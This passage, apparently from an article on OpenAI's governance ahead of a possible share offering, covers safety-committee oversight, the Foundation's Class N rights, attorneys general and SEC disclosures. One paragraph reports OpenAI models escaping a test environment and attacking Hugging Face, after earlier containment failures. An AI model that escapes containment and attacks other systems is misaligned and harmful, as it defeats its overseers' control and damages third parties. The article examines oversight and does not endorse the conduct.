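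A much harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the safety committee oversight of the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain the models. The incident raises doubts about whether part-time directors without dedicated staff can learn about problems in time to use their powers. It provides little evidence about pressure from public shareholders, since OpenAI was private.

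The attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed or kept people who undermined the mission. They would have an easier case against a sale of the Class N stock than against a series of cautious appointments or a model released too early, because courts are usually reluctant to second-guess directors' judgment. The threat of a lawsuit therefore probably does more to keep the Foundation from giving up its appointment rights than to make it use them well.

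### What a prospectus could reveal

Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the offering, and to release the documents that define the committee's authority. It also calls for the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives for the listing. These requests are addressed to OpenAI, with the attorneys general watching, rather than to the SEC.

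Disclosures the SEC already requires should resolve some of the questions. OpenAI would have to describe the rights of each class of stock in its prospectus and file its charter and bylaws, which would show how Class B holders vote and how shareholders can remove directors. OpenAI might also have to file the safety committee's contract as a material contract, although companies can sometimes redact sensitive terms.

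OpenAI's confidential June filing doesn't give investors any of this information. Companies usually have to make such filings public at least 15 days before they begin marketing the shares. California's attorney general would have to receive notice of a planned cut to the Class N rights at least 21 days before the Foundation consented to it, and so might know before investors did.
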